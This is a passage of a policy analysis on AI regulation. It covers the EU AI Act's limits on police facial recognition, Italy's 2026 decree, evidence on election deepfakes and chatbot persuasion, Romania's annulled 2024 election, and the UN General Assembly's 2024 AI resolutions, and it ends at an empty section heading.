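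Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023. Parliament gave up the total ban, and the governments accepted tighter exceptions than the Commission had proposed. The police may use live recognition only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
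- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The Commission had proposed 32 kinds of crime and a three-year threshold. It would also have let the police in an emergency ask for authorisation during or after the operation, while the final Act requires them to ask within 24 hours. Otherwise they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They must also complete a rights assessment and register the system. Police can use live recognition only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and that law may permit less than the Act does.

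The Commission later published non-binding guidelines. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, police cannot use live recognition to identify a shoplifter or run it in a broad, untargeted way.

The ban has a large gap because it covers only "real-time" identification. The Act counts short delays as real time so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. But if they record a crowd and search the footage the next day, the Act classes the system as high-risk rather than banning it. Police will then need authorisation within 48 hours of use, except when first identifying a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, and they may not run searches that have no link to an offence. A demonstrator who fears being identified may see little difference between a search during the protest and one the next day.

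### The exclusion of national security

Article 2(3) exempts from the Act AI systems that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission had proposed excluding only military uses, and Parliament had not asked for more. The member states added defence and national security. They could point to the EU's founding treaty, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

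The exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, as in the Council of Europe's treaty, so it can cover a private contractor or a police force. If the police then use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for security purposes, and the drafters considered that a system that also has civilian purposes should meet the Act's requirements.

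Unlike the treaty's exemption, the Act's exclusion is not conditional on respect for human rights law. Human rights treaties and national constitutions still apply, but anyone relying on them has to show that the surveillance violated a right, rather than that the agency failed to follow the steps in Article 5. The General Assembly's resolution 78/265 similarly covers only non-military AI.

### Police cameras at a demonstration

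Suppose the police in an EU city want to use live face recognition on cameras along the route of an upcoming large anti-government march. The ban in Article 5 applies unless an exception fits, because a law enforcement body would be identifying people in a public street as they pass.

In most cases, whether the police may use facial recognition at a march depends on their purpose. The exceptions don't cover compiling a list of those who attend or looking for people who vandalised shops at the last march. A general worry that the march could turn violent is too vague, because the threat has to be specific, substantial and imminent. The police would have a much better case if they had credible information that a named man intended to attack the marchers. If a murder suspect had told friends he would be there, the exception for serious crime could apply.

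The police also need a national law that allows live recognition for that purpose. Without one, they cannot use it even to find the murder suspect.

If there is such a law, the police have to show that the operation is strictly necessary. They would need to explain what harm might follow without the system and how using it would affect everyone else on the street. The Act requires limits on the time, the area and the people sought, and the police may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. A watchlist of one dangerous man, used on a single stretch of the route, could meet these conditions, but a watchlist of 5,000 people with criminal records could not.

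The police then carry out the rights assessment, register the system and apply for authorisation. In a real emergency they may start using the system before they apply, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They must report each use to the supervisory authorities. A match alone is not enough to justify a decision that harms someone, so an officer who stops a man because the software flagged him needs to check who he is before arresting him.

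Now suppose the domestic intelligence service runs the cameras because it believes foreign agents are directing some of the organisers. If the purpose is exclusively national security, Article 5 does not apply, so the Act requires no qualifying purpose, no national law allowing the operation, no rights assessment and no authorisation. National law may well require some of these, and the marchers could still invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, as the protester Glukhin did against Russia. If the service gives its matches to the police so they can arrest people for vandalism, that use is law enforcement and the Act applies to it.

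Some governments will be tempted to call a protest a security matter. The exclusion's wording does not make that label final, because a court could examine the operation's real purpose. But someone first has to find out about the operation and bring a case.

### Italy tests the exceptions

Italy has debated since 2026 how far a national law can go. Its government drafted a decree to align Italian law with the Act and allow the police to use facial recognition. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reports that ministers approved a revised version on 4 August.

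The decree is stricter than the Act on live recognition in one respect, because it does not permit its use to search for suspects. It permits the technology for preventing a specific and serious threat and for finding missing people and certain victims. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* sets out the other limits in the draft. An authorisation lasts at most 15 days, can be extended by up to 15 more, and must specify the area and the people sought. The police may compare faces only with a database made for that purpose.

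A public prosecutor grants the authorisation. Il Post calls this controversial, because in other parts of Italian criminal procedure a judge decides such requests, while the prosecutor represents one side of the case. The objection has some support in EU law. In a 2021 ruling on an Estonian case, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to authorise police access to telephone data. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that control would be divided between prosecutors and judges, but did not explain how.

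The larger dispute was over recognition after the event. According to Magenta, the July draft let the police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and store it for seven days. If a crime occurred, they could search the data for people already under suspicion. The government argued that collecting data and recognising people were separate stages, and that recognition would happen only after a crime.

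That is an attempt to use the gap between the rules for live and later identification. The authorities do not identify marchers on the day, but they have the data ready in case they want to do so later. Italy's data protection authority asked the government to state expressly that analysis could begin only after a crime, and found the description of the places covered too broad. A Commission spokesperson warned at the end of July that the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data. According to Il Post, ministers then limited how the police could use and reprocess data collected in public places.

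Another problem in the approved draft was an exception to the rule on deleting data. Police who run live recognition without authorisation must delete everything except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The data protection authority had asked the government to define this exception. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the draft still did not define it, and this was reportedly one reason the decree's publication was delayed. On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy was deploying live recognition and that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance in Europe.

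### Full ban or narrow exceptions

Supporters of a full ban worry that powers granted for exceptional cases will become routine. Once a city has paid for cameras and software to find a missing child, extending their use takes only a change in the law or the watchlist.

Italy's recent history offers them some support. Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* describes a police system called Sari Real Time, which the authority declared unlawful because it would have amounted to indiscriminate mass surveillance. Face recognition nevertheless came into use at Rome's Olimpico stadium. According to IrpiMedia, the interior minister told the Senate in March 2025 that the stadium system complied with privacy rules, but the data protection authority challenged it just over two months later and the ministry suspended it. The 2026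 decree could now supply the legal basis the system lacked. The technology was therefore in use before the law that could authorise it, although the authority's interventions also show that a regulator can stop a deployment.

IrpiMedia reports that a 2014 test at the stadium scanned 22,000 fans to identify five people, or 4,400 fans for each person sought.

The chilling effect is harder to measure. Someone who stays away from a march because of the cameras leaves no record, and turnout also depends on the weather, the cause and many other things. OHCHR bases its argument on how people are likely to behave when they think the police will identify them. That seems reasonable, particularly where the government punishes its critics, but legislators cannot use it to estimate how many people a given system would keep at home.

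The evidence on errors is better. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others. It also found that the fairest algorithms were among the most accurate. Errors are a good reason to reject poor software or to test a system before use, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban, since the best systems may largely avoid the problem.

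The case for exceptions starts with a missing child. If she disappeared an hour ago near a railway station and the police have a recent photograph, live facial recognition may find her before officers could look through the recordings. The harm of failing to find her is grave, the search is short, and people on the street have no reason to fear that the police want a record of their politics. Similar reasoning applies to an imminent attack. The Italian government argues in these terms. Its interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said "there is no generalised Big Brother", according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

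Requiring a court's authorisation can keep such cases narrow if the court is independent and has enough information to refuse, but it will not restrain the police much if judges approve nearly every request. The Act requires national authorities to report each year on the use of live recognition, and those reports should eventually show how often police request it, how often courts refuse and whether the searches succeed. Without such figures, governments are asking people to accept a known intrusion without knowing how large the benefit is.

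A full ban in the Act would also not have covered national security uses, and it could have encouraged governments to classify police operations as national security. The exceptions at least bring searches for missing people and dangerous suspects under common rules.

The Act has no special rule for protests, where live facial recognition is hardest to justify, so using it there is subject to the general assessment of necessity and proportionality. A country can adopt a stricter rule that bans live recognition at protests but still allows it in searches for missing children.

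### The Act in late 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The original bans, including the one on live recognition, have applied since 2 February 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The delay would cover, for example, systems that analyse job applications and loan requests (Euronews, 2025).

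Parliament backed the final text on 16 June 2026 and the member states on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which put a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected. This is one drawback of building rights protection on product law, since late standards also delay the protection.

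AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, reports in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027. These include the requirements for police systems that search recorded footage. The general duty to carry out a rights assessment will apply from the same date, but Article 5 separately requires one before police use live recognition.

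The omnibus also makes the assessment lighter. Users may refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already done, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to help them complete the rest. Reusing the earlier assessment saves work, but that assessment may not cover whether cameras keep people away from a protest.

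Another change could help with unequal error rates. A company needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a system works worse for an ethnic group, but EU law normally restricts such data. The Act already let makers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The omnibus extends this permission to users of those systems and to other AI developers, where strictly necessary.

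Legislators also extended Article 5 to prohibit, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the rule if the system is meant for this, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the supplier has not taken adequate precautions. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. This rule is closer to product law than the rule on live recognition is, because it makes the supplier responsible for a foreseeable defect.

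The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on the Commission's proposal in January 2026. They supported simplification in principle but wanted stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, and they opposed removing organisations' duty to give staff a sufficient understanding of AI. The final text keeps a softer duty, under which organisations must take measures to support staff's understanding but need not guarantee any particular level.

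The delay matters most when police search images they already have, which is the ordinary use of face recognition. Until December 2027, a force that films a march and searches the footage the next day must follow data protection law and any national rules, but the Act does not require it to seek authorisation.

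## Elections: from fear of deepfakes to rules on political content

The AI Act also covers elections. When governments say that AI threatens democracy, they often make several claims at once, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

The best-known claim is that faked content deceives voters. Establishing this requires evidence that many voters came across a fake, believed it, and then voted differently or stayed at home, not just a count of the fakes in circulation.

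Another claim is that chatbots can persuade voters, with or without lying to them. Researchers can test this by having some people talk to a chatbot that argues for a position, then comparing their views with those of people who did not, both soon afterward and again later. They would also need to know whether people will discuss politics with a chatbot without being paid to.

Governments also fear that large amounts of synthetic material will destroy trust and make voters doubt genuine recordings too. Testing this would require measuring trust over several years and separating AI's effect from the many other reasons people distrust politicians and the press.

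Finally, a few companies or officials may gain too much power over public debate because they control the models and the platforms. Whether they do depends on who can change a system's political behaviour, whether anyone has changed it, and whether outsiders could detect the change.

### Fakes in recent elections

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. His party lost by about five points. Nobody measured how many voters believed the recording or changed their vote because of it, though some commentators concluded that the deepfake had decided the election. In January 2024 a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary, which Biden won easily.

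Wider reviews have found less deception than many people expected. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral AI fakes or falsehoods in Britain's 2024 election and 11 in that summer's European and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Such reviews rely mostly on public posts, so they could easily miss fakes sent through private messages.

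In an experiment by the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, fake videos convinced nearly half of a representative American sample that invented scandals were real. Fake audio and plain false headlines were about as convincing, which suggests that the false claim mattered more than the technology used to present it.

The best experiments on trust concern politicians who dismiss a true story as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested this tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. It won back some support when people had read about a scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing video generators were common, so video may offer less protection against the tactic now.

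In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* that one operator could run "swarms" of thousands of AI personas to create a false impression of public agreement. Their article is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in an election.

### What the chatbot experiments found

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the larger of two major studies from December 2025. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

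In the average condition, the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its position. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the chatbots to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many governments fear most, added less than half a point on average.

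The researchers fact-checked more than 466,000 claims and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When they told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had started out opposed. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

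However, the errors do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A rule that removed every false claim would therefore probably leave most of the persuasive effect.

In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the gain remained a month later. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at under one point. The chatbots were better at winning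 over opponents than at rallying supporters. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where fewer people had fixed views, the shift reached double digits.

In all three countries tested (the others were Canada and Poland), the models in this study also made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

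A shift of three points on such a scale means that most people became slightly warmer or cooler towards a candidate they would have voted for or against anyway, not that three voters in a hundred changed sides. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted, and had agreed to talk to it. During a campaign, most people have other things to do than talk to a chatbot, and the opposing side can use chatbots too. The experiments show that AI can change political opinions more than most campaign methods do, but they do not show that it has changed an election.

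### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is a less clear case of AI damaging a vote than it first appears. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November with 22.94 per cent. The Constitutional Court validated that result on 2 December, and two days later the president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the second round was due and after some people had already voted in it, the court unanimously annulled the whole election.

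*Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* (Pieńkowski, 2024) describes reports by the intelligence services that TikTok accounts with more than eight million followers had promoted Georgescu and that about 85,000 cyberattacks had failed.

The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) rests on three main findings. One candidate's campaign had exploited social media platforms' algorithms and received preferential treatment from the platforms, which reduced other candidates' visibility. Material promoting him lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising. He had also declared a campaign budget of zero, which was inconsistent with the scale of the campaign and with the intelligence reports.

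The ruling mentions artificial intelligence only in general terms, in the court's summary of the intelligence reports and in statements of principle, such as that candidates must use AI openly. The judges did not identify a deepfake, a chatbot or any particular AI system. When they found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage, they referred to his manipulation of "digital technologies". Some English accounts claim more than the ruling does. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), in summarising the ruling, also attributes the inequality to one candidate's use of AI.

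The OECD's broad definition of AI includes systems that recommend videos, and in that sense AI was central to the case. The court described hidden advertising, hidden money and a platform's control over what people see, problems that have little to do with faked content.

The evidence was also thin for such a drastic step. The court did not estimate how many votes the campaign had affected or identify a particular false statement, and it relied heavily on intelligence reports that Georgescu could not challenge in court. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), published on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, called the decision extreme and deeply concerning. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) accepted that courts may cancel elections in exceptional circumstances, but recommended that they state the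 violations and evidence precisely and not rely on classified intelligence alone. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, did not examine the facts of the Romanian case. The human rights court also left the matter unsettled. It rejected Georgescu's application mainly because the right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one.

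The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. According to Agerpres' *Nicușor Dan* (2026), Dan said on 27 November 2026 that the court had not based its decision on Russian interference, although he maintained that Russia had tried to manipulate the vote. He promised a report setting out the evidence of Russian influence, but Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) notes that none has appeared two years after the annulment.

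### The rules that followed

Three sets of rules or principles now deal with these dangers in Europe and at the UN.

The AI Act classes as high-risk any system intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The category excludes tools whose output voters never encounter, such as software for planning a campaign's leaflet routes. A company that builds a canvassing chatbot will have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. A general chatbot that happens to discuss politics is not in the category, because its maker did not intend it to sway votes. But a party that turns one into a canvassing tool may take on the developer's duties.

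The Act's labelling duty, in Article 50, has applied since August 2026, though older systems get extra time to meet the marking requirement. Developers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that other software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines.

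The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in most respects since October 2025, covers paid messages and those from parties and candidates, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. Each advertisement must be labelled as political and show who paid for it and which election it concerns. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only with their explicit consent, and may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions. In the three months before a vote, firms may not sell political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU. These rules fit the Romanian case better than the AI Act does, although Romania already required labels on election material and failed to enforce this in time.

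The UN *Global Principles for Information Integrity*, which Secretary-General António Guterres published in June 2024, are soft law. They call for public trust and resilience, healthy incentives, public empowerment, independent media, and transparency and research. They call on technology companies to label AI-generated content and move away from business models that put engagement above human rights, and on governments to protect free expression and a free press.

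### A cloned voice two days before the vote

Suppose that on a Friday evening, 50,000 voters in an EU country receive a fake voice message that imitates an opposition candidate. The voice says that she has withdrawn from Sunday's election and that her supporters can stay at home.

The voice-cloning tool would not be high-risk under the AI Act, because its maker sells it for dubbing and audiobooks and did not intend it to influence votes. The maker must still ensure that the tool adds a machine-readable mark to its audio. The mark might help investigators on Monday, but voters cannot hear it and the Act does not require a messaging service to check for it. A skilled sender could also use free software that adds no mark.

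A campaign firm that sent the message would have to disclose that the voice was artificial. If it acted for a rival party, the message would also need a political advertising label and the sponsor's name. The sender will ignore these rules because complying would reveal the deception, so in practice the rules give the authorities grounds for a fine. A private supporter who made the recording at home might be exempt from both duties, because the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use and the advertising regulation exempts personal opinions. The candidate could still rely on national laws against impersonation or election fraud.

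Under the UN principles, the messaging company should have a plan for the election and the parties should not spread the recording, but neither would break any law by ignoring the principles.

None of this works quickly. After the New Hampshire calls, US regulators took about two and a half weeks to confirm that existing law on automated calls covered AI voices, and longer to fine the consultant. The candidate's best hope on Saturday would be to issue a prompt denial and have the electoral commission, broadcasters and her opponents all repeat it. South Korea has gone further than the EU by banning deepfakes in campaigning for 90 days before an election. The ban makes the offence clearer but does little to stop an anonymous sender.

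### The free-expression objection

The main argument against such rules is that governments cannot be trusted to decide which political speech is false, because officials have an interest in the answer. Even a mild rule can lead platforms to remove lawful material to avoid fines, and a politician who cannot label a joke correctly may decide not to publish it.

This has been the official position of the United States since January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans in the name of fighting misinformation. His government closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for deleting references to misinformation from the main federal guidance on AI risk. In December 2025, the government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner,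 and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country, accusing them of promoting censorship of Americans.

Vice President Vance cited Romania in Munich in February 2025, arguing that a democracy was not very strong to begin with if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy it. The case supports part of his argument, since the court cancelled the votes of about nine million people on evidence that most of them could not check.

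More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one on free-speech grounds.

Governments use accusations of "disinformation" against their opponents. In 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, and a court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for talking about the killing of civilians in Bucha. International experts on free expression had warned in a 2017 joint declaration that general bans on "false news" are too vague to be compatible with human rights law.

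Defenders of the European rules reply that labels add information without removing speech, since a voter who learns who paid for an advertisement can still watch it and agree with it. They also argue that impersonating a candidate is different from expressing an opinion, and that a law against it does not require an official to decide which political claims are true. These are good answers for the rules on labelling and sponsorship. They are weaker for duties that require platforms to reduce vaguely defined risks to public debate, and they do not answer the objection to annulling an election.

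Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in the autumn of 2025, blaming the new transparency regulation. Established parties can reach voters in other ways, but a new party with little press coverage may find this much harder.

### Information security in Russia and China

Russia and China describe the problem as one of information security. Western governments mostly use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting networks and data from attack, while the Russian and Chinese concept also treats the content of information as a possible threat to the state. In 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct under which countries would have promised to help curb information that undermines another country's political, economic and social stability, or its "spiritual and cultural environment".

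A faked recording of a candidate could fit that description, but so could accurate reporting of election fraud. The European rules aim, at least in principle, to protect a voter's ability to form an opinion, including one hostile to the government, whereas the 2011 code would have protected the political order from such opinions.

Since September 2025 China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content, much as the EU does. But Chinese providers must also make sure that their systems do not produce material that incites people to subvert state power, and opposition parties cannot compete for national office in China. Labels therefore serve a different purpose there than in the EU. When governments jointly endorse "information integrity" at the UN, some may be agreeing to protect themselves rather than voters.

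### Persuasion and power

Most of the new rules deal with faked or hidden content, where the evidence of an effect on elections is weakest. These rules impose little burden and are fairly easy to justify, and a fake could still matter in a close race. But a chatbot that discloses that it is AI and argues mostly from true facts would satisfy Article 50. The experiments suggest that it could still be very persuasive, because the participants who changed their minds knew they were talking to a machine.

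The advertising regulation focuses on targeting. This focus can protect privacy and stop a party from making conflicting promises to different groups, but personalisation added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Persuasion depended most on how developers had trained and instructed the model.

A few EU provisions come closer to addressing the problem. The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm, but it is unclear whether a changed vote counts as such harm. The Act also classes chatbots built to win votes as high-risk, though the rules for that category do not yet apply. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. The code does not cover small models, yet Hackenburg and colleagues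 made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by adding software that picked its most convincing replies.

Concentrated power gets the least attention. The same experiments compared two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but differed in their later training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and users had no easy way of knowing this. Vargiu and Nai want developers to disclose what they train their models to achieve, and they want limits on the use of AI for political outreach. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their effect on elections, and in December 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of the Romanian vote. Article 5 of the Council of Europe's treaty could support wider measures, but the treaty is not in force. If a company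 quietly retrained a popular chatbot to favour one party, the labelling rule would require it only to tell users that they were talking to AI.

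## The UN General Assembly: from agreement in 2024 to a divided vote in 2026

The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations, unlike the EU, whose rules on political content bind those who operate in its 27 member states. But every state has a vote in the Assembly, so its resolutions show what governments as different as Norway and North Korea will accept. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. In November 2026 its members split 79 to 57 over a draft on AI governance, although it contained a sentence on human rights that all of them had accepted before.

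### Two resolutions without a vote

The United States led the negotiations on the first text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as resolution 78/265. The draft had 55 sponsors, not including China, when it came out on 11 March 2024. When the Assembly adopted it ten days later, more than 120 other states had joined the United States in backing it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, an account by UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department. China was among them, according to an Associated Press report carried in Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

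China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July as resolution 78/311. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

Each resolution has numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly recommends action. In the first paragraph of each, the Assembly resolves to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides" between and within countries. The later operative paragraphs differ between the resolutions.

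| Subject | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | States must respect, protect and promote them throughout a system's life | National AI plans should fully respect, promote and protect them, and international cooperation must respect them |
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States should not use it, or should stop | No provision |
| Privacy | Protect personal data, including while testing systems | No provision |
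| Safety and oversight | Test before release, let outsiders report faults, label AI content, have people review automated decisions | Weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI and similar tools |
| Help for poorer countries | Funding, skills, computing and technology transfer | The same aims in more detail, with training courses, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres |
| Markets | Encourage innovation and investment | Provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |

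The firmest language in either text is in paragraph 5 of the American one. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that cannot be operated without breaking human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. But the paragraph names no such systems, and nobody is responsible for identifying them. UNESCO's recommendation, by contrast, singled out social scoring and mass surveillance. A government that scans demonstrators' faces can claim that its cameras comply, and no UN body will rule on that claim. Most of the practical safeguards are weaker still, because the Assembly only "encourages" them, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities.

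The July text does address some harms, asking states to counteract racism and algorithmic bias and to remove the barriers that women, disabled people and Indigenous peoples face. But it focuses mainly on people who do not yet benefit from AI, and offers little to those whom a system has already judged or watched. For example, a ministry planning to buy crowd-scanning cameras would find a reason in 78/265 to question whether to use them at all, but would mostly find reasons in 78/311 to seek help in running them.

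The paragraph on a non-discriminatory business environment related to a particular Chinese grievance. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to attack proposed American sanctions on investment in China's AI sector. The United States did not block the paragraph, but it could keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and did, because the resolution is not binding and "non-discriminatory" is open to interpretation. Both texts also provide for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to share technology against its will.

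Democracy is almost absent from both texts. The American resolution lists damage to information integrity among the risks of AI in its preamble, and recommends labels that help people recognise manipulated content. Neither text mentions elections in its paragraphs on human rights.

### Where the human rights clause came from

Paragraph 5 of the March resolution combines two older ideas, one of which is that people have the same rights online as offline. The Human Rights Council adopted that principle in 2012, and the General Assembly included it the next year in a resolution on privacy, after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance.

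The other idea is that some systems can never be lawful, as OHCHR argued in 2021. It wanted governments to ban the sale and use of such systems, and to place a moratorium on high-risk ones until safeguards were in place. The March clause has the same two parts, but the Assembly made both milder. The clause mentions only use, and it restricts high-risk systems only after someone has concluded that the risk is "undue".

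The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/213, on the promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies, on 19 December 2023. Both of the 2024 resolutions cite it, so they continue the Assembly's work on human rights as well as on development. The American resolution also cites a 2022 resolution on privacy in the digital age, but the Chinese one does not.

The preamble of China's text reaffirms resolution 78/265 as a whole, so the sponsors did not reject its clause on unlawful systems, but they left the clause out of their own operative paragraphs. The omission matters because UN delegations build new texts from phrases in old ones. Phrases that sponsors keep repeating become hard to remove, but a phrase can drop out of later texts if sponsors only cite the resolution that contains it.

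### Why both texts leave out military AI

Resolution 78/265 uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to mean systems "in the non-military domain". The July resolution states more bluntly that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.

Both texts exclude military AI partly because of how the UN divides its work. The Assembly considered them under an agenda item on economic and social development, while disarmament goes to its First Committee and to the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Fu pointed to those talks when he introduced China's resolution, and said that China would support a separate Assembly text on military AI. The exclusion also helped diplomatically, because the two sponsors are military rivals and neither could have brought the other into a consensus on a text that covered the other's weapons.

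The resolution's exclusion of the military domain is narrower than those in the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act, because it does not mention national security. A civilian intelligence service that tracks journalists is not obviously in the military domain, so the call to stop using unlawful systems should cover it. Governments that fought hard to keep their security agencies out of the binding texts accepted the resolution without a vote. They risked little, because nobody can enforce such a resolution against an intelligence service.

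### The promises of the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future, combined the two approaches. It too is non-binding. Governments committed to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital and emerging technologies, to set up safeguards, oversight and remedies for people whose rights are harmed, and to ensure that their laws on surveillance and encryption comply with international law. On AI, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance, to form partnerships for capacity-building and to consider voluntary funding for it. The Assembly settled the details of the panel and the dialogue by consensus in resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

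On the morning the Pact was adopted, Russia proposed an amendment to bar the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua, three of the six states that voted with Russia, co-sponsored Russia's draft on AI two years later.

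### The general debate of September 2026

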